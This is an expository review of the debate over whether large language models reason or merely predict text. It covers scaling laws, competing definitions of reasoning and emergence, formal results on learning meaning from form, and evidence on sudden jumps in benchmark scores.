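# Predicting text and reasoning about the world: the evidence on emergent abilities in large language models

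## The two questions and the terms they use

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every piece of text that might come next. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over enormous amounts of existing writing, mostly from the web, and adjust it until its probabilities fit what the writers wrote. This stage doesn't target arithmetic or programming in particular. Yet large models do arithmetic, write working programs and prove theorems, while small models of the same design mostly do not.

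Researchers disagree about two questions, which they often conflate. The first is whether predicting text differs from reasoning about the world, and whether an experiment could show the difference. The second is whether larger models have new kinds of abilities, or only appear to because of how people score them. Both disputes involve the words "reasoning" and "emergent", and people use each word in at least three senses.

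### Learning by prediction

Before text reaches a model, software splits it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for". As the next token, their simplified model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces essays, proofs and answers to questions. After the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model puts a high probability on "Charles" and, once "Charles" has been added, on "Darwin".

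Training uses the same probabilities, except that the right next token is already there in the text. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to that token and charges a penalty:

loss at one token = −ln(probability of the correct token)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, the penalty is ln 4, about 1.39. The penalty falls to about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and rises to about 4.6 at 0.01. Researchers call the average penalty over all tokens the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and lower is better. An average loss of 1.39 corresponds to about as much uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The program then shifts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This process is called pre-training, and a model with no further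 training is called a base model.

The formula depends only on the probability of the token that came next, not on whether the text is true. But the text contains a good deal of information about the world. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model could learn some mathematics from the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2", and some literary history from a sentence that says who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. A model could also just store those two sentences, and its loss on them would be equally low.

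### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss, or sometimes a test score, to scale: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the measure of scale being varied, L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows, and α sets how fast the loss approaches it. The exponents are small. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves without a floor to the measured losses of language models and found an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters. At that exponent, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters, according to the lecture notes *Deep Learning for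 Physicists* (2026).

A small drop in loss can make a long text much more probable under the model, because the loss is an average per token and the gains multiply over the text. If the loss falls by ΔL, the probability the model assigns to a text of n tokens rises by a factor of e^(nΔL). For a thousand tokens and a drop of 0.05, the factor is e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

Size is also only part of scale. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and it outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute, because Gopher had seen four times less data. The Chinchilla scaling law accordingly has separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

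L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that the first term, E, is the part of the loss that no model could remove, the second is the loss added by having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in language, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text.

Scaling laws are curves fitted to data, so they may not hold beyond the range of that data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that a single exponent describes the relation between loss and compute poorly. In its experiments the exponent was about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale, so the gains slow down. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds scaling laws even in rigorously tuned models of a few million parameters, though it too advises care in extrapolating. The rate of improvement may therefore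 change with scale, but the loss still falls smoothly.

The loss falls smoothly, but performance on a downstream task, meaning a test of something useful such as addition or exam questions, may not improve smoothly. The loss is an average over trillions of tokens, so it can fall smoothly while performance on one small task follows almost any pattern.

### Base models and reasoning models

Few people use a base model directly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that a base model given a question might continue with a list of related questions, since such a list is plausible text. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. This is still imitation and uses the same loss. They also adjust the model towards answers that people prefer.

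Reasoning models receive additional training, usually through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The model makes several attempts at solving a mathematics problem or writing a program. An automatic checker scores each attempt, for example +1 for right and −1 for wrong, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the availability of such checks as one reason the method became central to OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before the final answer.

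*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) contrasts pre-training, which makes a token more likely because it appeared in existing text, with reinforcement learning, which makes a token more likely because the attempt that contained it earned a reward. McGoldrick compares them to two chess programs. One predicts what a grandmaster would play. The other has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win, so it would be odd to call it a move predictor.

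The comparison is somewhat too favorable to reasoning models. McGoldrick's chess program has searched everything, while a reasoning model explores only by sampling its own output, starting from habits it acquired in pre-training, and researchers dispute how much reinforcement learning adds to those habits. But the comparison does show that "next-token predictor" describes how a reasoning model produces its output and only part of how it learned. The argument that a model cannot reason because it only learned to imitate text therefore has a false premise when applied to a reasoning model. The premise is true of a base model, but it doesn't by itself show that the model cannot reason.

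### Three senses of "reasoning"

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews the definitions of "reasoning" in use and concludes that what people mean by the word "is not clear at all". Part of the problem is historical. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) discusses the work of Jason Wei and colleagues on chain-of-thought prompting, in which "reasoning" means producing intermediate text before a solution. Wei's team acknowledged some doubt about whether the word fits what happens inside the network, but they left that doubt out of their paper's title. The technical reports for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then adopted the term. Most of the current debate uses the word in one of three senses.

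In the behavioural sense, a model reasons if it gives valid multi-step answers to a wide range of problems. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends this sense, arguing that people also learn many ways of reasoning by imitation and that some kinds of reasoning don't require understanding. It concedes that reasoning without understanding remains brittle and prone to common-sense errors.

**Mechanism.** A model reasons if it produces its answers by a general internal procedure rather than by remembered cases or a collection of shortcuts. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes the sceptical side, arguing that these models generate distributions over tokens and do not reason symbolically. This describes the output correctly but does not settle much about the mechanism, since a network could compute its distribution by any method, including long addition.

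**Meaning.** A model reasons only if it grasps what its words refer to. The best-known argument for doubting that models do is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns the patterns in their messages. It can keep up small talk, but it can't help when one of them needs advice on fighting off a bear. One reply that van Duijn and colleagues report is that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text contains. They also cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers who answered thought that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

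When adding 347 and 586, a model that writes out the carries and arrives at 933 has the behaviour. It has the mechanism if something in the network handles carrying in a way that would work for any two numbers. Meaning would require that "347" stands, for the model, for a quantity of things that one could count. A pocket calculator gets sums right by a general procedure, but hardly anyone credits it with meaning, so a system can have the mechanism without meaning. Researchers can test behaviour directly, and mechanism with more effort. Meaning is harder to test, and van Duijn and colleagues judge that the philosophical dispute over it is partly about words.

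Test results can understate or overstate a model's ability. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow from linguistics the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the behaviour on a given occasion. A base model may give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one and still fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format. A model may also pass without having the capacity the test is meant to measure, if the answer was in its training data.

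### Three senses of "emergent"

**Sudden with scale.** Wei was also lead author of the 2022 paper that listed emergent abilities of language models and gave the term its usual meaning, an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes the rest of the definition, which adds that extrapolation from small models would not have predicted the ability, and that performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs. An ability could meet the first condition without the other two if it improved gradually and predictably as models grew.

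**Not explicitly trained for.** In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) find other papers that call any ability "emergent" if nobody explicitly trained the model for it, such as analogical or legal reasoning. Nearly everything a base model can do would qualify, because pre-training targets only the next token. An ability can also qualify when the training text contains examples of it. OpenAI never trained its 2019 model GPT-2 to translate, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* reproduces passages from GPT-2's training text in which French phrases appear next to their English translations.

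**The complex-systems sense.** This sense comes from physics, particularly Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". An engineer can use a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, to predict how water flows without tracking individual molecules. Krakauer and colleagues hold that emergence requires this kind of coarser description, which predicts a system's behavior without the microscopic detail. For a language model, someone would have to find a small number of internal variables that account for an ability without reference to the billions of individual parameters. A sudden jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. Krakauer and colleagues don't count it as emergence when a program improves suddenly because its last necessary piece has been added.

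The 2022 paper cited Anderson for its general definition of emergence, as *Emergence* (2025) recounts, but it measured abrupt jumps in performance. Berti and colleagues conclude that such a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. In most of the literature, "emergent ability" still means an ability that fits the 2022 definition.

### Why the questions are separate

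This report addresses two questions. Is there a gap between predicting text and reasoning about the world that scientists can state and test? Are the abilities of larger models qualitatively new, or do they look new because of how researchers measure them?

Answering one question does not answer the other. Suppose a model adds long numbers by the correct general procedure but sometimes makes mistakes, and every increase in scale makes them rarer. Its accuracy improves smoothly, although it is reasoning in the mechanism sense all along. Now suppose the training data for the next, larger model includes the test questions with their answers, which researchers call contamination, and the model is big enough to store them. Its score jumps because it has memorised the answers. Krakauer and colleagues warn that contamination is hard to rule out in practice, because outsiders usually do not know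 what was in the training data.

Individual studies can also address one question without the other. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside a small network trained on Othello moves. They didn't compare models of different sizes, so their result bears on reasoning but not on jumps. Similarly, showing that a jump disappears under a different metric, the rule that turns outputs into scores, doesn't change the model or how it gets its answers.

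The evidence comes from many kinds of research. Theorists work out what a system must learn in order to predict text well. Other researchers plot scores against scale, train many models under controlled conditions to see when an ability appears, or try to forecast an ability before it appears. Some build small artificial worlds, such as board games, where they know every rule and can check what a network has recovered. Others examine the internal workings of large models to trace how they produce an answer. Some tests change the surface details of a familiar problem but keep its logic, and other studies compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Both camps also cite benchmark scores and solved open problems. Van Duijn and colleagues sort such evidence into three levels: what a model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether the model uses that information.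 Evidence about use supports the strongest conclusions, but it is scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's parameters, which restricts most such work to small models and narrow tasks.

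## Arguments from theory: what learning to predict text can teach

Some researchers hold that the training task alone is enough to tell whether a language model understands text, without looking inside the model. Others start from the same task and reach the opposite conclusion. Most of these arguments depend on a definition or an assumption that is easy to miss.

### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Such intentions are about things outside language, such as a window to open or the balance of a bank account. A language model's training data contains the expressions but not the intentions. Bender and Koller argue that a learner cannot work out the relation from expressions alone, and they conclude that a system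 trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus that intercepts messages sent between two islanders over an undersea cable. One islander sends the other instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has met "coconut" and "rope" in much the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", so it replies that the idea is cool, the usual response to messages about mangos and nails. The islander accepts this, but Bender and Koller argue that she does so only because she supplies the meaning herself. No such stock reply would help her if a bear attacked.

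The argument makes a claim about what meaning is and predicts that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice in such cases. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because Bender and Koller restricted it to systems trained purely on predicting text. They allowed that a learner might pick up some meaning from data that goes beyond form, such as photographs paired with captions. Chatbots have had further training, so the argument as stated doesn't cover them, only base models trained on text alone.

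Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the position its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together according to how often they combine, with an element of chance. Much of their paper is about other risks, such as biased training data, but they also explain why fluent output fools people. In their account, readers interpret any text by forming a picture of the writer's beliefs, intentions and background knowledge. Readers do this even when the text comes from a program that has no intentions, and so they find coherence that they supplied themselves.

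They also cite experiments in which apparent understanding vanished once researchers removed superficial cues. Bender and Koller describe one involving BERT, Google's 2018 model, which had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When researchers added negated versions of the test items, so that single words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's performance fell to chance. Such results show that fluent text and a good score are weak evidence of understanding. But *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* goes further and denies that generated text rests on any model of the world. Neither the training task nor the habits of readers can establish that claim, because it is about the inside of the network.

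Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's output has no meaning because the model lacks the intentions that meaning requires. Someone who says "A bat is stuck in the window" may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she believes it is an animal and it turns out to be a cricket bat, most people would judge that what she said is false, even if her listeners took her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention helps to fix what the sentence means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since a speaker's intention also determines which language's conventions apply. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output. If they are right, a model's proof means nothing until somebody reads it, but its steps could still be valid.

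### Replies from what text contains

A common reply is that predicting text well requires modelling whatever produced it. A model's expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true ones, which depend on facts. In a large collection of correct sums, "933" follows "347 + 586 =" because 347 and 586 add up to 933. A system that gave the right probabilities for every such sum, including sums it had never seen, would have to compute something equivalent to addition. Theorists have proved that, for artificial worlds with finitely many states, exact prediction is enough to recover the structure of the world.

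No real model predicts exactly, though, and the training pressure towards any one skill can be tiny. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. A model that goes from giving those answers a probability of 1% to being certain of them lowers its average loss by less than 0.000005. Learning to add would therefore lower the loss, but the argument doesn't show that a model will learn addition rather than a simpler approximation that is usually right.

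Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such thing can exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The concept gets its meaning from its relations to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory.

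Text contains evidence of those relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. They also cite a 1980 result in which physicists reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from measurements of just one. They argue that researchers can't tell from a model's training data and architecture whether it has the right concepts, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

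Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but they consider this one part among many. Bender and Koller think the link to something outside language is the essential part, and that similarity between words is only a weak reflection of it, not enough to build a catapult. Because the two sides define meaning differently, no experiment on a model will settle their disagreement.

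One can also accept that words must refer to things but deny that each speaker needs contact with those things. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. Van Duijn and colleagues report an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that language models may inherit reference from that community in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring to others cannot settle which bat a speaker means, except in rare cases, such as when the speaker repeats an overheard remark.

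### Formal results on meaning from text

Programming languages offer a cleaner case, because what a program does when it runs can serve as its meaning. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown a program running, and argued that it could not learn to execute one. But real code contains assertions, such as a line stating that x equals 3, and these are informative about what happens when the program runs because programmers mostly write assertions that hold.

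Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could learn from assertions. Their learner has unlimited computing power and an oracle that correctly answers whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. After finitely many questions, the learner has to produce a representation of each expression. A second program, without the oracle, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context.

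This is possible if each expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic. The learner runs through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the first string that is equal to it according to the oracle. Two expressions get the same label exactly when they have the same value.

Learning meaning from text alone can be impossible when the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small Python-based languages, each with its own hidden number M, which may be infinite. A program in one of these languages picks a number n and checks whether n < M. If M is infinite, the check is true for every n the learner tries. But the results would be the same if M were one more than the largest n tried, and in that language the check is false for every larger n. The learner can't tell the two languages apart,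 so whatever representation it settles on will be wrong for one of them.

The proof requires the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. A human who could ask only such questions would also fail if n had no limit, so the theorem limits what anyone can learn from assertions. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

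A result from the following year points the other way. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, studied entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". They began with an unrealistically simple speaker who picks sentences at random from all those the speaker believes. Write p(xy) for the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then:

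x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

Once such a speaker has said x, repeating x is as likely as saying any other sentence the speaker believes. If x entails y, the speaker always believes y too, so y is as likely to come next as a repeat of x. If y is sometimes false when x is true, y is less likely than the repeat. Anyone could therefore test whether x entails y by comparing these two probabilities in a model that had learned them perfectly.

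People don't talk like that, so the main theorem assumes speakers who follow principles set out by the philosopher Paul Grice. They weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against how long or complex it is, and gain nothing from saying what the listener can already infer. For these speakers the rule is:

x entails y if and only if p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$)

The sign $ marks the end of the text. Each side of the equation compares the probability of adding y with the probability of stopping. On the right, the writer has just stated y, so repeating it conveys nothing new. If x entails y, then adding y after x conveys nothing new either. In both cases only y's length or complexity affects the comparison, so the two ratios are equal.

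The theorem assumes that the model has learned the true probabilities. Estimating them by counting sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for entailments between four-word sentences, which is roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as many. A neural network can generalise instead of counting, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because the rule uses p(yy), the probability of sentence y appearing twice in a row. People rarely repeat a sentence like this, so getting that probability wrong adds little to a network's training loss.

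Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the rule on models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It separated entailed from non-entailed sentences better than chance on a range of standard test sets, and on the broad ones it worked better for models that predicted text better. But entailed sentences were mostly more likely to come next, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely. The likely cause is the theory's assumption about speakers. In samples of books, news, reviews and encyclopedia articles, between 0.24% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, while Grice's principles would predict about 0.001%. People repeat themselves, for example when they explain something. So the probabilities carry information about meaning, as the 2022 theorem predicts, but not in the form derived there.

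### Whether errors must compound

A different argument concerns how models produce text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, contends that a system which writes one token at a time and builds on its own output must eventually go wrong. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) quotes the description of such models as "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". If each of n steps fails with probability e, independently of the others, then:

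P(all n steps correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each step is 99% accurate, the chance that every step succeeds is about 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. The conclusion that long sequences almost always fail also assumes that every step is equally risky and that every error is permanent.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to the assumption that every token has the same error rate. Most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and context, and only a few key tokens carry a real risk of error. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 carry a 1% risk and the rest carry almost none, the whole text comes out right about 82% of the time. The chance of a correct text still falls exponentially, but with the number of key tokens instead of the length of the text.

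Independence can also fail in the other direction, when early errors make later ones more likely. In training, a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the effect in an older language model and found that errors accumulated faster than the length of the text grew. When the model always chose the most probable token, it made over 70% more errors than its step-by-step error rate implied. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If a step fails with probability q after correct work, and c measures how strongly earlier errors add to the risk, the failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1). The formula's values have not been fitted to data, but it illustrates how compounding could be even worse than the simple calculation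 suggests.

Correcting errors changes the result far more. Suppose each step introduces an error with probability e, and once there is an error, each later step repairs it with probability r. The chance that the work contains an error settles at e/(e + r). If e is 1% and r is 20%, that is about 5%, so the work is free of error about 95% of the time, whether after 1,000 steps or a million.

A model can correct a mistake only if it has some sign that something has gone wrong. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* found such a sign in models that multiplied numbers without intermediate steps. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, but the models predicted it more accurately and more confidently when the earlier digits were correct than when they were wrong. The earlier mistakes made the last digit less accurate, but the models' internal states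 also differed between correct and incorrect work, and further training might make use of that difference. Outside checks, such as running a program's tests, give a much clearer signal.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a formal version of the decline, using a measure of error under which later tokens can never bring an output closer to the correct one. That measure suits a task such as copying out a long number, where every digit must be right. But a chain of thought can contain a mistake and its correction and still end in the right answer. Errors compound only when neither the model nor an outside check detects them.

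### Computation with and without intermediate steps

Longer chains of thought create more chances for error, but they also extend what a model can compute. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, but the layers run one after another. The number of layers therefore limits how many successive steps, each depending on the last, the network can perform in one pass. A longer problem adds work that the network does in parallel, but it doesn't raise this limit.

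A person following a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row needs one step per instruction. A model that must state the final order immediately has to work it out in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth circuits can simulate any transformer that answers in one pass, provided that its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The circuits belong to a class called TC⁰ and have a limited number of gates, some of which can check whether most of their inputs are on. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but showing that these transformers can't solve a given problem usually requires one. The cup problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits can get slowly deeper as the input grows. One pass is too shallow for it only if NC¹ is larger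 than TC⁰. These transformers can't work out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit if some problems solvable in polynomial time need more than logarithmic memory.

Most complexity theorists believed both conjectures when Merrill and Sabharwal published, but neither had been proved. Resolving the better-known question of whether P equals NP would not by itself settle either one. Some limits do not depend on a conjecture. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed that a single pass of a transformer with fixed numerical precision falls into a smaller class, AC⁰. Mathematicians had proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

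Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit, because every token the model writes becomes input and goes through all the layers again. With 100 layers and 1,000 written tokens, up to 100,000 layer operations can run in sequence. In the cups example, the model can write down the new order after each instruction, so it only has to carry out one rearrangement at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out how much power the extra tokens add. If the number of extra tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can solve the cup problem and every other problem that requires keeping track of a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any polynomial in the input length, transformers with a slightly modified design can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.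 These constructions don't rest on unproved conjectures, but whether the extra tokens are necessary does depend on them.

The theorems describe what a fixed network can compute as problems grow without limit, so they don't rule out a 100-layer model that handles every list of rearrangements anyone actually gives it. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Still, they weaken the argument that producing one token at a time is too shallow a process for reasoning. A model's failure to answer at once is also weak evidence that it can't reason, since most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

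### Emergence as a simpler description

A model's abilities are emergent in the complex-systems sense only if there is a simpler description of what goes on inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues look for four signs of such a description: a reorganisation as the network grows, compressed representations that the network uses, a small set of building blocks that encode the regularities in the data, and skills that carry over from one task to another.

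Emergence is hard to show in language models. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms interact, and nobody selected the atoms for that purpose. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts produce complex behaviour. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts its parameters to fit a vast record of what people know. Such systems can still have emergent properties, as flocks of birds do, but complex behaviour alone is no evidence of emergence because the complexity may have come from the data. The more information about the world text contains, the weaker the case for emergence, so anyone who answers the octopus argument by pointing to the richness of text also weakens the claim that the resulting abilities are emergent.

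Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends the opposite view. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, yet nobody can derive the whole network's behaviour from it, and Havlík considers this the same kind of emergence that physics and biology study. He cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the trained network as much as choosing all new starting weights. This shows that the details of training are hard to predict, but it doesn't supply the simpler description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Ross McKenzie, in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property more loosely, as a property of a system that its parts lack, and notes that nobody has shown unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for it. By that definition, addition is emergent in any network that can add, since no single neuron can, but it is also emergent in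 a pocket calculator, since no single transistor can add.

Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They define intelligence as solving many kinds of problems with a few compact ideas and little effort. Physicists, for example, extended the inverse-square law from gravity to electricity and sound. A calculator has many capabilities, but it cannot adapt its method for one kind of problem to another. Krakauer and colleagues think language models show emergent capability at best, citing the networks' enormous size and energy use.

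Because this definition requires economy, no test score could establish emergent intelligence. A model that proved a famous theorem through a vast and wasteful search would be very capable, but not intelligent in this sense. It could still be reasoning in the mechanism sense, since a general procedure remains general even if it takes a lot of computation. To find evidence for intelligence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, researchers would have to look inside the network and show that it reuses the same compact procedure across very different problems.

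## Scaling curves: sudden jumps, and whether the metric makes them

Theory doesn't settle what any particular model has learned, so much of the dispute over emergence is about test scores. On a plot of arithmetic scores against model size, several models in a row may fail nearly every question and the next one may get most of them right. In 2022, plots like this convinced many researchers that large models acquire some abilities suddenly. A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that the suddenness came from how the tests were scored.

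### Jumps in published results

GPT-3's addition is the best-known case of a sudden jump. OpenAI trained the model in eight sizes. On three-digit sums, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80% (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*).

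Many other cases come from BIG-Bench, a set of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Scores on most tasks improved steadily as models got larger, but on others they stayed near zero across several model sizes and then rose sharply, which the BIG-Bench team called "breakthrough" behaviour.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected published results, mainly from the model families GPT-3 (OpenAI), LaMDA and PaLM (Google), and Gopher and Chinchilla (DeepMind). For each test, they plotted the score against training compute, with one point per model, and looked for curves that stay near chance and then rise well above it. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt starts with a few solved examples and ends with the question.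 The table shows some of their cases, with the models on either side of each jump.

| Test | Family | Largest model near chance (parameters) | First model clearly above chance (parameters) | Training compute of that model (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 10²³ |
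| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with four options per question. TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

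GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance on the Word in Context test, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the next-token objective, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without these changes, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. A model's failure at one size is therefore poor evidence that larger models of the same kind will fail, even when the failure has a plausible explanation.

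Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it helped only large models. For example, prompting LaMDA to write out its steps improved its answers to math word problems only at about 10²³ FLOPs and above.

Two researchers on Wei's team sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand to find out which kinds tend to jump. They found no clear pattern, and arithmetic, the standard example of emergence, had a relatively low share of jumps. The sorting involved some judgement. Berti and colleagues report that a periodic table task scored high on BIG-Bench's own measure of abruptness, but Wei and colleagues list it as improving smoothly.

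Wei and colleagues then checked whether the small models were making progress that didn't show up in their scores. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumps and measured the loss on the correct answers. The loss was already falling at sizes where the score was still near chance, so the small models were improving at something. On the three tasks where the model has to write out an answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the point where the score jumped. Wei and colleagues call this bend in the loss curve an "elbow".

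The three multiple-choice tasks are harder to interpret, because the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. A model that guesses between two options and always puts 99% on its guess is right half the time, and its average loss is about 2.3. A model that puts 50% on each option is no better at picking the right one, but its loss is only 0.69. A falling loss can therefore mean that a model has become less overconfident, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

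### What the gaps between models can hide

The models in these plots are far apart in size. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the larger of those two took about 43 times as much compute to train. The plot would look the same whether Gopher's ability rose steadily across that range or jumped at a single point.

Google trained the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA on more than twice as much text as the 29-billion-parameter one, so the extra data may partly explain its success at arithmetic. Each point on the curves is also a single training run, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of the random seed, the number that fixes a run's starting weights and data order. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs of the same size can split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, even under a continuous metric.

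Scaling curves look smoother in a larger sample of models. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang, which analysed 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition, though some curves were wavy and a few fell at large sizes. But pooling so many model families can smooth out jumps, because if each family jumps at a different size, the average will climb gradually.

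The size at which an ability appears also differs between model families. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance but the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, despite having over twice as many parameters and using more compute. They suggest that PaLM's better training data and differences in architecture may explain this.

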